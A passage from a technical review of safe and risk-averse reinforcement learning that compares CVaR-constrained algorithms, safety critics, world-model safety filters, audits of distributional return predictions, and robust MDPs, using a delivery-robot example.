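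The robot's behavior on either side of the limit is harder to defend. It would reject a 2.1% crash probability however large the gain. Below 2%, it counts only the lost delivery against a crash. If the short route's average return were only slightly above 6, the robot would still take it on 40% of trips.

### Safe on average

The robot's critics estimate two averages and no variance. This is enough to limit the probability of a crash, because every crash has the same cost, but not to limit severe harm when some episodes do much more harm than others. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average four times the limit. The Lagrangian method would not correct this, because λ responds only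 to the average cost.

Researchers who want to prevent such episodes therefore need risk estimates again, this time for cost. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its average. It adds a second kind of critic to SAC:

1. One network estimates the mean of the cost still to come, and another estimates its variance.
2. The algorithm treats the cost as a bell curve and calculates its CVaR as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is about 0.8 for the worst half of outcomes and 1.75 for the worst tenth.
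3. The policy maximises reward minus λ times this CVaR, and λ rises whenever the CVaR is above the limit.

Suppose a crash does 50 units of damage. The short route's average damage is 2.5, so the robot could take it every time under a limit of 5 on average damage. The route's CVaR at the 10% level is 25, so the same limit on CVaR would prevent this. Approximating the damage with a bell curve gives a CVaR of only 21.6. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), the same researchers warn that the bell curve may underestimate costs. They add a version that learns quantiles, as IQN does, and find that it behaves more conservatively.

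The first test of WCSAC used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Each step the robot spent in a hazardous area counted as 1 toward a limit of 15 per episode. The percentages in the table show what share of outcomes, starting from the worst, each version of WCSAC averaged.

| Method | Average return | Average cost | Average cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
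| SAC with a Lagrangian limit on average cost | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, 90% | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, 50% | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, 10% | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

The Lagrangian agent met its safety cost limit on average, but its worst episodes had more than twice the safety cost of the unconstrained agent's worst episodes. Only the most cautious version of WCSAC kept the safety cost of its worst tenth of episodes below 15, and it had the lowest return in the table. The 90% version should behave almost like the Lagrangian agent, yet it had a higher return and less than a third of the safety cost. With only three training runs per method, some of these differences may be due to chance.

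Tetteh and Fleming found that a limit on CVaR can also fail. They first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost on three navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, although most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. On one of these tasks, they then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including a critic that learned the quantiles of the cost and a state that included the remaining cost allowance. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, against a limit of 25.

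On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit, including one that penalised only average cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that agents can control their worst episodes only in tasks where they can often be both safe and successful. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were rare or earned almost no reward. Tetteh and Fleming present this only as a pattern in eight tasks, because all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks.

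### Too cautious to find the safe path

A strict limit can also stop an agent from discovering a safe solution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a version of the Guarded Maze with separate costs. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. The limit is 5. When the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so it meets a limit on average cost. But the worst 5% of episodes cost 20, so an agent with a limit on CVaR, the average cost of those episodes, should take the long path.

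The Lagrangian agent always learned the short path. WCSAC learned the long one in only six of ten training runs, and in three of ten when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. Agents that failed could get stuck without taking either path. McCarthy and colleagues think that WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long path early in training and then explores it too little to correct the mistake. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent can avoid the path even if it has never had a bad experience there.

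Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-Averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), uses a separate policy to collect experience. It trains several critics and shifts each action towards those with a high optimistic score. The optimistic estimate of reward is the critics' average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, while the estimate for the CVaR of the cost subtracts a multiple instead. The policy that the agent will eventually use still trains as in WCSAC.

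ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. It also needed fewer training steps, about 230,000 instead of 308,000 with the more frequent guard. The researchers had helped both algorithms by adding a small reward near the long path after early agents failed to explore it.

In a simulation of a building with random power cuts, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC at almost the same worst-case cost, about 703 compared with 700, both under the limit of 720. Neither algorithm guarantees safety during training. ORAC is optimistic, so it tries actions because their cost might turn out to be low. This is harmless in a simulated maze but could be dangerous for a robot on a real street.

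### Pessimism where the critic is unsure

When mistakes during training matter, researchers often make the cost critic pessimistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate the probability of failure. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that this often inflates the cost estimates or makes them nearly the same for every action. If all actions look about equally dangerous, the policy can't learn from the critic which ones are safer.

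Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates its pessimism:

1. For each recorded step, it estimates how strongly a small change in that example would affect the critic's weights. A large effect indicates ignorance.
2. It gives more weight to pessimism where this ignorance is large, and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above average.
3. After each update, it picks out the steps with the most uncertain estimates and moves these estimates towards those of similar steps about which the critic is more confident.

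Bethell and colleagues tested the critic on six simulated tasks. In four of them, a car had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The other two involved a robot arm and a running robot with a speed limit. The table shows the average cost per episode.

| Task | No safety critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goals, easier | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
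| Car, goals, harder | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| Car, buttons, easier | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| Car, buttons, harder | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| Robot arm | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| Running robot | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

They report about 40% fewer safety violations. Their example is the easier button task, and it compares the new critic with an agent that had no safety critic. In three of the six tasks, the new critic had a slightly or substantially higher safety cost than the standard critic but earned more reward. In the harder button task, it earned 7.69, compared with 2.48 for the standard critic and 6.45 for the conservative one. The results are better evidence that targeted pessimism makes agents less timid than that it generally improves safety by 40%.

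Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, take ignorance into account by estimating both the mean and the variance of the agent's belief about its risk. Their agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but has to learn where its actions lead. It counts the outcomes of each action and uses the counts to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps. A standard inequality then limits how likely the true risk is to exceed the estimate by an amount k:

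probability ≤ variance / (variance + k²)

Suppose one action has an estimated risk of 1% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and another has an estimated risk of 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The chance that the true risk is above 5% could be as high as 20% for the first action, but at most about 3% for the second. An agent that considers only the estimated risk would choose the first action. Mitta and colleagues' agent can avoid that action, and it explores freely where no action is critically risky.

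### Filters that override an action

A safety filter leaves the agent's policy unchanged and checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter in Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions from camera images. For each predicted state, the filter estimates how close the robot would come to failure even if it did its best to stay safe. If the robot could no longer reliably avoid failure from that state, a backup policy takes over.

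The filter can miss a danger if the world model's predictions are wrong. In one example, the training data contained no cases of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen there, it showed the car jumping to a safe place.

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, therefore also treats very uncertain predictions as failures. They train an ensemble of models to predict the next state and measure how much the models disagree, leaving out the randomness that each model expects. They set the threshold for disagreement using separate recordings, so that the filter rarely rejects familiar movements.

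The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, chance and ignorance combined | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

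UNISafe halved failures and increased successes. The version that did not separate chance from ignorance had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished, so in this test, distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty mainly prevented unnecessary caution. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real robot arm repeated 50 recorded movement sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower.

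A failure rate of 20% is still high, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot guarantee safety. The world model can be wrong even in familiar situations, and the ensemble may not reflect the model's uncertainty. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, for example, the networks disagreed less as their errors grew. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by estimating the model's error from its predictions while the robot operates, then planning for the worst outcome within that error. The paper reports better safety than existing filters in simulation and on real hardware.

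Filters can also block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs that differ in how they learn from examples labeled safe or unsafe. The design that trained a separate network only on these labels and left the world model unchanged blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

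## Whether learned risk estimates are true

A risk estimate makes an agent safer only if it is accurate where the agent uses it. Suppose the delivery robot's network predicts the correct means for the two routes, 7 and 6, but assigns the crash risk to the wrong route. If the robot maximises CVaR, it will take the short route and crash on one trip in twenty.

The six views therefore depend to different degrees on the accuracy of such estimates. Learning whole return distributions, or limiting the CVaR of harm as WCSAC does, makes an agent more careful only if the network's predictions are right. The first two views need no separate risk estimate, so evidence that networks predict risk badly strengthens their case. Inaccurate predictions affect the CVaR gradient and return capping less, because these methods score complete episodes by the returns the agent received.

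### Guarantees for small problems

Researchers can prove a good deal about quantile learning, the method behind QR-DQN, when the agent stores a separate entry for every state. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with m quantiles and T rounds of updates, the estimates' distance from their final values shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/T). An agent with twice as many quantiles therefore needs about twice as many updates to get equally close to those values.

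Those final values are not exactly the true quantiles. Ordinary learning converges to the true mean, but quantile learning generally does not, as *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) notes. If rewards are bounded, the remaining error in the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of quantiles. In an example from *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023), an agent with two quantiles puts half the probability on a return of 20, which never occurs, while an agent with 100 comes very close to the true distribution.

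A small error in the predicted distribution can also mean a large error in its tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that the error in CVaR over the worst fraction τ of outcomes is at most δ/√τ, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. Suppose the robot's network leaves out crashes and predicts a return of 10 for every trip by the short route. Its mean is only 3 points too high, but its CVaR is 30 points too high at the 10% level and 60 at the 5% level. The error at the 5% level is the largest the bound allows.

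The convergence proofs do not extend to neural networks, because a network uses the same weights for many states, and correcting one prediction can make others worse. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether a network's risk estimates are true.

### Replaying the game from saved states

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared the predictions of trained agents with what happened when they played on from the same states. The audit concentrates on states where the predicted risk could change a decision. To find them, Prasad takes the two actions with the highest predicted means and computes

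excess Wasserstein gap = (Wasserstein distance between their return distributions) − (difference between their means)

If we match the returns of the short and long routes from worst to best, they differ by 56 points in the worst 5% of outcomes and by 4 points in the rest, so their Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 56 + 0.95 × 4 = 6.6. Their means differ by 1, so the excess gap is 6.6 − 1 = 5.6. The windfall route is never worse than the long one, so the distance between them equals the difference in their means. Both are 3, and the excess gap is zero.

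A positive gap means that each action is better than the other in some part of the distribution, so a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one may choose differently. With a gap of zero, any monotone risk measure ranks the actions in the same order as the mean does. The audit then proceeds in four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play and collect 2,000 different states.
2. Rank these states by their predicted excess gap, and select 49 from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
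3. Restart the game from saved copies of each selected state, force one of the two actions, and let the agent play on. Do this 2,000 times for each action.
4. Compute the excess gap of the actual returns and compare it with the prediction.

Prasad counts a predicted trade-off as refuted if it is larger than the upper end of a 95% range for the measured gap, and as confirmed if the measured gap is larger than chance alone would produce. Prasad estimates the gap due to chance by comparing two halves of the returns from a single action. Both tests correct for the large number of states.

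The audit covered 33 agents trained on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The percentages in the table are for the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, and the last column covers all audited states.

| Algorithm | Refuted, Breakout | Refuted, Seaquest | Refuted, Asterix | Confirmed, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 0 of 441 |
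| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% | 0 of 441 |

Prasad refuted only 5% to 20% of the predictions further down the ranking, but these were not necessarily more accurate, because a small predicted gap is hard to refute even if the true gap is zero. To account for this, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states and repeated the test. The refutation rate in the top 2% was 81% with shuffled predictions and 79% with the real ones, so the networks assigned their largest predicted trade-offs to states no more accurately than chance.

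The clearest errors came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. In some states the agent had already missed the ball and could not recover it, so all 2,000 continuations gave the same return. The network still predicted different risks for the two actions, with an excess gap of up to 0.44. One in five of the top Breakout states for QR-DQN was like this.

The average correlation between predicted and measured gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every algorithm and game. These low correlations are only weak evidence that the predictions were inaccurate, because even a perfect network's predictions would have barely correlated with the measured gaps. No trade-off in these games was large enough to confirm, so those gaps were mostly noise. The results show that the networks produced many false alarms, but not that they would miss a real danger.

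### A game with real risks

An audit may confirm nothing because it can't detect anything. Prasad tested for this with RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent either takes a certain reward of 0.5 or gambles on a coin toss that adds a stake to that reward or subtracts it. The stake varies by step and is visible to the agent. Both choices have the same mean reward, so any stake above zero adds a known amount of risk without changing the expected reward.

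For QR-DQN, Prasad confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, and the other four states had a stake of zero. The correlation between predicted and true gaps was 0.92, and the action with the higher predicted CVaR was the safer one at least 99% of the time. In a second version with stakes as low as 0.05, the audit still confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs.

The audit can therefore detect real risks, and QR-DQN can learn them, at least when they are visible and follow immediately from the agent's choice. In this respect, the delivery robot's choice of route is more like RiskyGrid than Breakout. But the robot may crash on only one trip in twenty, or one in ten thousand, which gives the network far fewer examples of the bad outcome than a coin toss does.

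### Two audits that went wrong

Prasad's first two attempts gave convincing but false results, and both mistakes would be easy to repeat. In the first, the saved copy of each game included its random-number generator. Every restart therefore played out the same way, so the actual returns did not vary and all the predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed only because a game with random events was behaving predictably.

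The second mistake made the networks look too good. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the measured excess gap is above zero even when two actions are equally risky. In one Breakout state with widely varying returns, this error averaged about 0.07 with 200 restarts per action and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. Prasad had counted any gap above 0.05 as real, and so wrongly confirmed two thirds of the predicted trade-offs when the gaps were all noise. The final audit used 2,000 restarts per action, which reduces the error by a factor of about three, and set a separate threshold for each state.

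### Following the predicted CVaR

False alarms matter less if the network still picks the safer action. Prasad tested this on the top-ranked states where the two actions clearly differed in their true CVaR at the 10% level. The table shows how often the safer action had the higher predicted CVaR, and how often it had the higher predicted mean.

| Algorithm and game | Choice by CVaR was safer | Choice by mean was safer | States |
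|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 81% | 44% | 27 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 35 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 52% | 48% | 27 |
| C51, Breakout | 65% | 71% | 17 |
| C51, Seaquest | 28% | 56% | 18 |
| C51, Asterix | 36% | 57% | 14 |

QR-DQN's predicted CVaR was useful for picking the safer action in Breakout, but it was worse than chance in Seaquest and no better than chance in Asterix. In Breakout, choosing by predicted CVaR gave a true CVaR that was on average 0.20 below the better action's, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the shortfall was 0.65 when choosing by CVaR and 0.30 when choosing by the mean. IQN's predictions identified the safer action 79% of the time in Breakout, compared with 42% for the mean, but only 47% of the time in Asterix, compared with 73% for the mean. Prasad found nothing an engineer could use to judge in advance whether to trust the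 predictions.

The samples are small, so the exact percentages could easily change with more states. The result for Breakout also suggests that the predicted means were wrong. If choosing by the mean had lost 1.36 points of CVaR because of real trade-offs, the measured excess gaps in those states would have averaged at least 0.27, well above the gaps of about 0.07 that the audit could usually detect. More probably, one action was better both on average and in the tail, and the network had the two means in the wrong order. An agent that only maximises the mean would make the same mistake.

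### Where the errors come from

Prasad attributes the false alarms to a combination of bootstrapped targets, a policy that keeps changing during training, and function approximation, which all three algorithms share. With bootstrapped targets, the network learns its prediction for one state partly from its own predictions for the next, which depend on the current policy. An accidental error in one state can therefore pass to the states before it. Function approximation generalises from one state to others, so the error can also spread to states that look similar.

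Several findings support this explanation:

- C51 and IQN store distributions differently from QR-DQN but made the same kind of error, so the storage format is unlikely to be the main cause.
- The same network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly.
- When Prasad trained the same algorithm again from other random starting points, the new networks typically reproduced only about 4% of the size of a top predicted trade-off. A real feature of the game should have appeared in all of them.
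- More practice did not help. In Breakout, QR-DQN's refutation rate was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4.

None of this isolates the cause of the errors. The agents in RiskyGrid also learned from bootstrapped targets with a neural network and a changing policy, yet their predictions were accurate. Their task was short and all their choices had the same mean, so errors had less chance to build up.

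Selection explains why the largest predictions were the least reliable. If the true gap is zero in all 2,000 states and the network's errors are random, the 40 states with the largest predicted gaps are the 40 with the largest errors. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any engineer who checks the most alarming predictions first.

Prasad tried three repairs:

- Ensembling: averaging the distributions of five networks removes some of the errors that differ between them. The refutation rate fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Prasad could now confirm eight trade-offs in Breakout, but still none in the other two games.
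- Risk-sensitive training: a version of QR-DQN that maximised CVaR at the 25% level had a refutation rate of 88% to 98%. It chose its actions differently but still learned its distributions from its own predictions.
- Recalibration: Prasad fitted a curve that converts predicted gaps into measured ones. Such a curve can shrink the predictions but cannot put them in a different order. It worked in RiskyGrid. In MinAtar it cut the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, after which they no longer indicated any real trade-off.

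Prasad goes somewhat too far in concluding from the last test that the networks contain no usable information about true risk. In games without confirmable trade-offs, shrinking the predictions towards zero is the right correction, so the test cannot show what the networks would have learned about larger risks.

### Results from other tasks

Errors were also large in other experiments, though some methods did much better than others. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) trained agents on four simulated robots, froze their policies and compared predicted returns with actual ones. IQN's predicted spread was 1.2 times the true spread on one robot, but 2, 5 and 11 times on the others. Their own method's predicted spread was between 0.7 and 3 times the true spread. They did not test whether predicted differences in risk between actions were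 real, but an agent that overestimated the spread elevenfold would rate almost every action as dangerous.

They also tested a disaster with a probability of 0.5%. Any fixed number of equally likely returns, such as QR-DQN's quantiles, is too coarse for some rare disasters, and six algorithms with 128 such returns misjudged this probability by a factor of more than 100. Haußmann and Kandemir's method, which learns a continuous density, was off by less than 20%. It was much less accurate about how bad the disaster would be. For CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, its error was 6.9, while an older algorithm with 2,048 returns had an error of 0.30.

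The strongest contrary evidence comes from tasks with better training targets. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) used a standard machine-replacement problem and drew fresh samples of the training targets from a simulator. C51 and IQN both found the best policy for CVaR at the 10% level. In most training, each recorded step shows only one of its possible outcomes. Groom and colleagues warn that under those conditions their own algorithm would underestimate the spread of outcomes in a random environment.

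They also compared several algorithms on 1,578 state-action pairs from a simulated robot task, with the policy held fixed. C51's predictions were the closest to the real returns, with an average error of 12.2, compared with 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for a more recent algorithm, Value Flows. But Value Flows performed well when it had to learn its own policy, so an algorithm can predict return distributions poorly in this test and still perform well.

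The accuracy of learned return distributions also depends on the training objective. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) used several objectives to train agents in mazes. Some objectives produced distributions that closely matched the real returns, while others produced distributions that were visibly wrong. Only the successful objectives give an unbiased training signal even when the agent sees one sampled outcome at a time. This fits Prasad's suspicion that the training targets cause the error, and it suggests that a better objective might remove some of it.

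### Correcting the estimates afterwards

Instead of improving the network, an engineer can measure its errors on fresh data and widen its predictions accordingly. This is the idea of conformal prediction, which Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, adapt to returns in tasks that never end:

1. Train a distributional algorithm on part of the recorded data.
2. For each state in the rest, add up the next k observed rewards and complete the return with a sample from the learned distribution.
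3. Record how far each completed return is from the predicted mean.
4. Find the distance that covers 90% of these errors, and use the predicted mean plus or minus that distance as the interval for a new state.

The algorithm also reweights the recorded data to resemble the states and policy the engineer needs predictions for. With enough data, the probability that the interval contains the return is at least 90%, minus an allowance for errors in the weights and in the learned distribution. The allowance for errors in the learned distribution shrinks as k grows, because the completed returns then depend less on the network.

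In two small test problems, the conformal intervals contained close to 90% of returns, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles were too narrow and contained fewer. Conformal prediction can therefore correct a network's overconfidence, but an interval with 90% coverage can still leave out the worst outcomes. On the short route, 95% of trips return 10 and the rest crash, which gives a mean of 7. An interval from 4 to 10 covers 95% of trips, so it meets the 90% target even though it leaves out every crash.

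The coverage is also an average over states, so intervals that are too narrow in dangerous states can be offset by intervals that are too wide in safe ones. Gan and colleagues tested a version whose intervals have the same width everywhere, so the widths cannot show that one action is riskier than another. They mention other error measures that could make the width vary, and they leave using such intervals to choose actions for future work.

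*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar correction into training, and its algorithm scored well on MinAtar. The algorithm adjusts its quantiles until they cover 90% of the training targets, but those targets contain the network's own predictions for later states. If the network predicts a nonexistent risk in the next state, quantiles that match the target will include that risk too. Prasad notes that both corrected methods might do better than the three in the audit, which did not include them.

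### A more decisive test

The audit is the most direct evidence so far about whether distributional agents predict real differences in risk, but it has one author, and no other group appears to have repeated it. Others could do so cheaply, since Prasad has released the code and data and the computing cost less than nine dollars. The more serious limitation is that chance hardly ever made one action riskier than another in the games chosen.

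Prasad also audited two QR-DQN agents that others had trained on full-size Atari games. In Breakout, all 14 of the largest predicted trade-offs were false. In Seaquest, only 2 of 14 were false, but the predictions there were too small to refute. Both agents had trained without the random repetition of actions used in the audit, so the spread they predicted could not have come from chance in the game.

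A better test would use a long game in which dangers of known size, some common and some rare, arise in normal play. Prasad has no such game, and RiskyGrid is too simple to substitute for one. The test should record missed dangers as well as false alarms, and it would need many more restarts for rare disasters. With 2,000 restarts, there is about a 14% chance of never seeing a disaster that happens once in 1,000 games.

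To decide between the views, researchers would also have to compare how agents behave. One group of agents would choose actions by a learned CVaR, with and without a conformal correction. A second group, with the same network size and experience, would only maximise an average, but would use the budget method's state and reward, set to produce the same aversion to risk. If the first group suffered fewer actual disasters for the same average return, that would be good evidence for explicit risk estimates. If the second group did as well or better, designers would have little reason to act on even a plausible predicted distribution.

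## Whether risk aversion helps when the environment changes

Even a perfectly accurate return distribution describes only the environment where the agent learned it. When winter raised the short route's crash risk from 5% to 20%, the delivery robot that maximised average return was on the wrong route, while the one that maximised CVaR was already on the right one. Maximising CVaR protects an agent against some unplanned changes because a high CVaR guarantees a high average return even if bad outcomes become more common, up to a limit.

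### An adversary who changes the odds

Imagine an adversary who can change the probability of each outcome after the agent has chosen its policy. The adversary may multiply any probability by a factor between 0 and 1/τ, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The lowest average return the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR over the worst fraction τ of outcomes:

CVaR(G) = min over w of E[w × G], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/τ and E[w] = 1

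Here w is the factor by which the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/τ, the maximum, until they add up to 1, and setting the rest to zero. The expected value is then the average over the worst fraction τ of the original outcomes.

At the 10% level, the adversary can raise the short route's crash probability from 5% to 50%. The route then averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, which equals the CVaR found earlier and is the lowest average possible for any crash probability up to 50%. The risk-neutral robot's choice is already wrong once the crash probability passes 1/15. An adversary that can multiply probabilities by at most 1/0.75 can raise 5% to 1/15, which is why the robot was indifferent between the routes at a CVaR level of 75%.

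Caution lowers the robot's average reward if the short route doesn't become more dangerous. While the crash probability stays at 5%, the cautious robot gives up one point per trip on average, and it would give up four if repairs made the short route perfectly safe.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove a matching result for tasks with many steps. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors whose product along any sequence of states is at most 1/τ. The lowest average return under these changes equals the static CVaR of the whole return. This is because the probability of a sequence is the product of its step probabilities, so the step factors multiply into a single factor for the sequence. That factor lies between 0 and 1/τ and averages 1, which is the condition in the formula above. The equality is exact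 only if the adversary can use the whole history when changing a step.

At the 10% level, static CVaR limits the adversary to a tenfold increase in probability across all steps combined. The adversary can make one unlucky step ten times as likely, or two unlucky steps about 3.2 times as likely each. Iterated CVaR allows a tenfold increase at every step. On the route with icy mornings, static CVaR allows the overall crash risk to rise from 0.5% to 5%, and the short route still scores 7. Iterated CVaR allows the chance of ice to rise from 10% to 100% and the chance of a crash on ice to rise from 5% to 50%. Together these make a crash a hundred times as likely, which gives the score of −20.

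Entropic risk puts a price on changes instead of a limit. The adversary may replace the original probabilities p with any others, q, but pays for the difference:

entropic risk of G = min over q of { average of G under q + (1/α) × KL(q, p) }

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the short route with an α of 0.04, the adversary's best choice is a crash probability of 37%, the same as in rsVAC's pessimistic model. Because any factor is allowed, the protection doesn't suddenly end at any crash probability, but the guarantee weakens as the environment changes more. At a crash probability of 20%, for example, the guarantee is an average of at least −3.7, and the true average is −2. In a task with many steps, the adversary incurs a penalty for the change at each step, and the expected penalties add up.

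### Naming the possible changes

Designers can also state directly which changes they want the agent to withstand. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of possible tables. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return R under the worst table P in the set:

max over π of min over P of R(π, P)

If the robot's designer thinks the crash probability could be up to 6%, the short route's worst-case average is 6.4, and the robot takes it. If the designer thinks it could be up to 20%, the worst-case average is −2, and the robot takes the long route. The designer still has to choose a number, but a maximum crash probability is easier to discuss with a road engineer than a fraction of worst outcomes.

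With an arbitrary set of tables, the problem can be very hard. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent without memory can guarantee no more than it would get by choosing at random every time. An agent with memory can choose at random once, see the reward and pick the right action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3. A robust agent therefore doesn't have to stay cautious permanently, which supports the case for agents that learn to adapt through varied training.

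Grand-Clément also proves that even calculating the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Most practical methods therefore assume that the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state, or each state and action, independently of the others. The Bellman equation then needs only one addition, a minimum over the possible probabilities:

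v(s) = maxₐ min over P(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

This assumption, called rectangularity, makes efficient algorithms possible but can make the agent too pessimistic. The robot would have to plan for ice on the short route and a flood on the long one on the same day, even if the two never occur together. Iterated risk can be too pessimistic for the same reason. Chow and colleagues credit Takayuki Osogami with showing that iterated coherent risk measures are equivalent to robust problems of this type.

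A less pessimistic model, called "lightning does not strike twice", allows at most k departures from the normal probabilities in one episode. The agent can plan for this by including the number of departures so far in its state. But as Grand-Clément notes, the agent normally sees only what happened next and not the probabilities behind it, so it may be unable to count the departures.

Risk and robustness are so closely connected that designers may ask whether they need both. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) use one risk measure for chance and another for ignorance. They acknowledge that a single measure could in principle cover both, but they prefer two because the result is easier to interpret. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know exactly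 how incomes are distributed. A single CVaR would describe the poorest 5% in the policymaker's overall estimate of incomes, whereas two measures can describe the poorest 5% in the worse half of the income distributions that the policymaker considers possible.

### Dangers that had no probability in training

Reweighting cannot add a flood or a collapsing bridge to a long route that returned 6 on every training trip, because multiplying a zero probability by ten still gives zero. Entropic risk has the same limitation, because the adversary would incur an infinite penalty for giving any probability to an outcome that originally had none.

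Very rare dangers are nearly as much of a problem. If one training trip in 1,000 had ended in a crash, CVaR at the 10% level would protect against an increase in the crash rate to only 1%, and the robot would take the short route. To protect against an increase to 20%, the designer would have to set the level at 0.5%, and the robot would have to learn from the worst one in 200 trips.

A robust Markov decision process can account for a new danger only if the designer anticipates it and adds it to the model. Suppose the designer adds the possibility that the long route floods on up to 10% of trips, with a reward of −50 each time. The route's worst-case average reward then falls from 6 to 0.4, and the robot can compare this with the short route's worst case.

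Another approach lets the adversary move the outcomes themselves by a limited distance. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider all return distributions that have a given mean and variance and lie within a given Wasserstein distance of the learned one, and minimise the worst risk among them. These distributions can include returns that the learned one does not. But the algorithm takes the distance and the variance from an ensemble of critics. If every critic predicts exactly 6 for the bridge, both are zero, and the only distribution left is that prediction.

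### Tests with moved obstacles and new winds

Chow and colleagues used a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of about 3,300 squares and 80 obstacles to test the protection that CVaR offers. Each move carried a penalty of 1 point, and hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the trip. On 5% of moves, the vehicle went in a random direction. They calculated a risk-neutral policy and a policy for CVaR at the 11% level on the same map, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with a probability of 50%. In 400 trips on 20 changed maps, the risk-neutral vehicle failed more than 120 times and the CVaR vehicle only 5 times. On successful trips, the CVaR vehicle's penalties were 4% higher.

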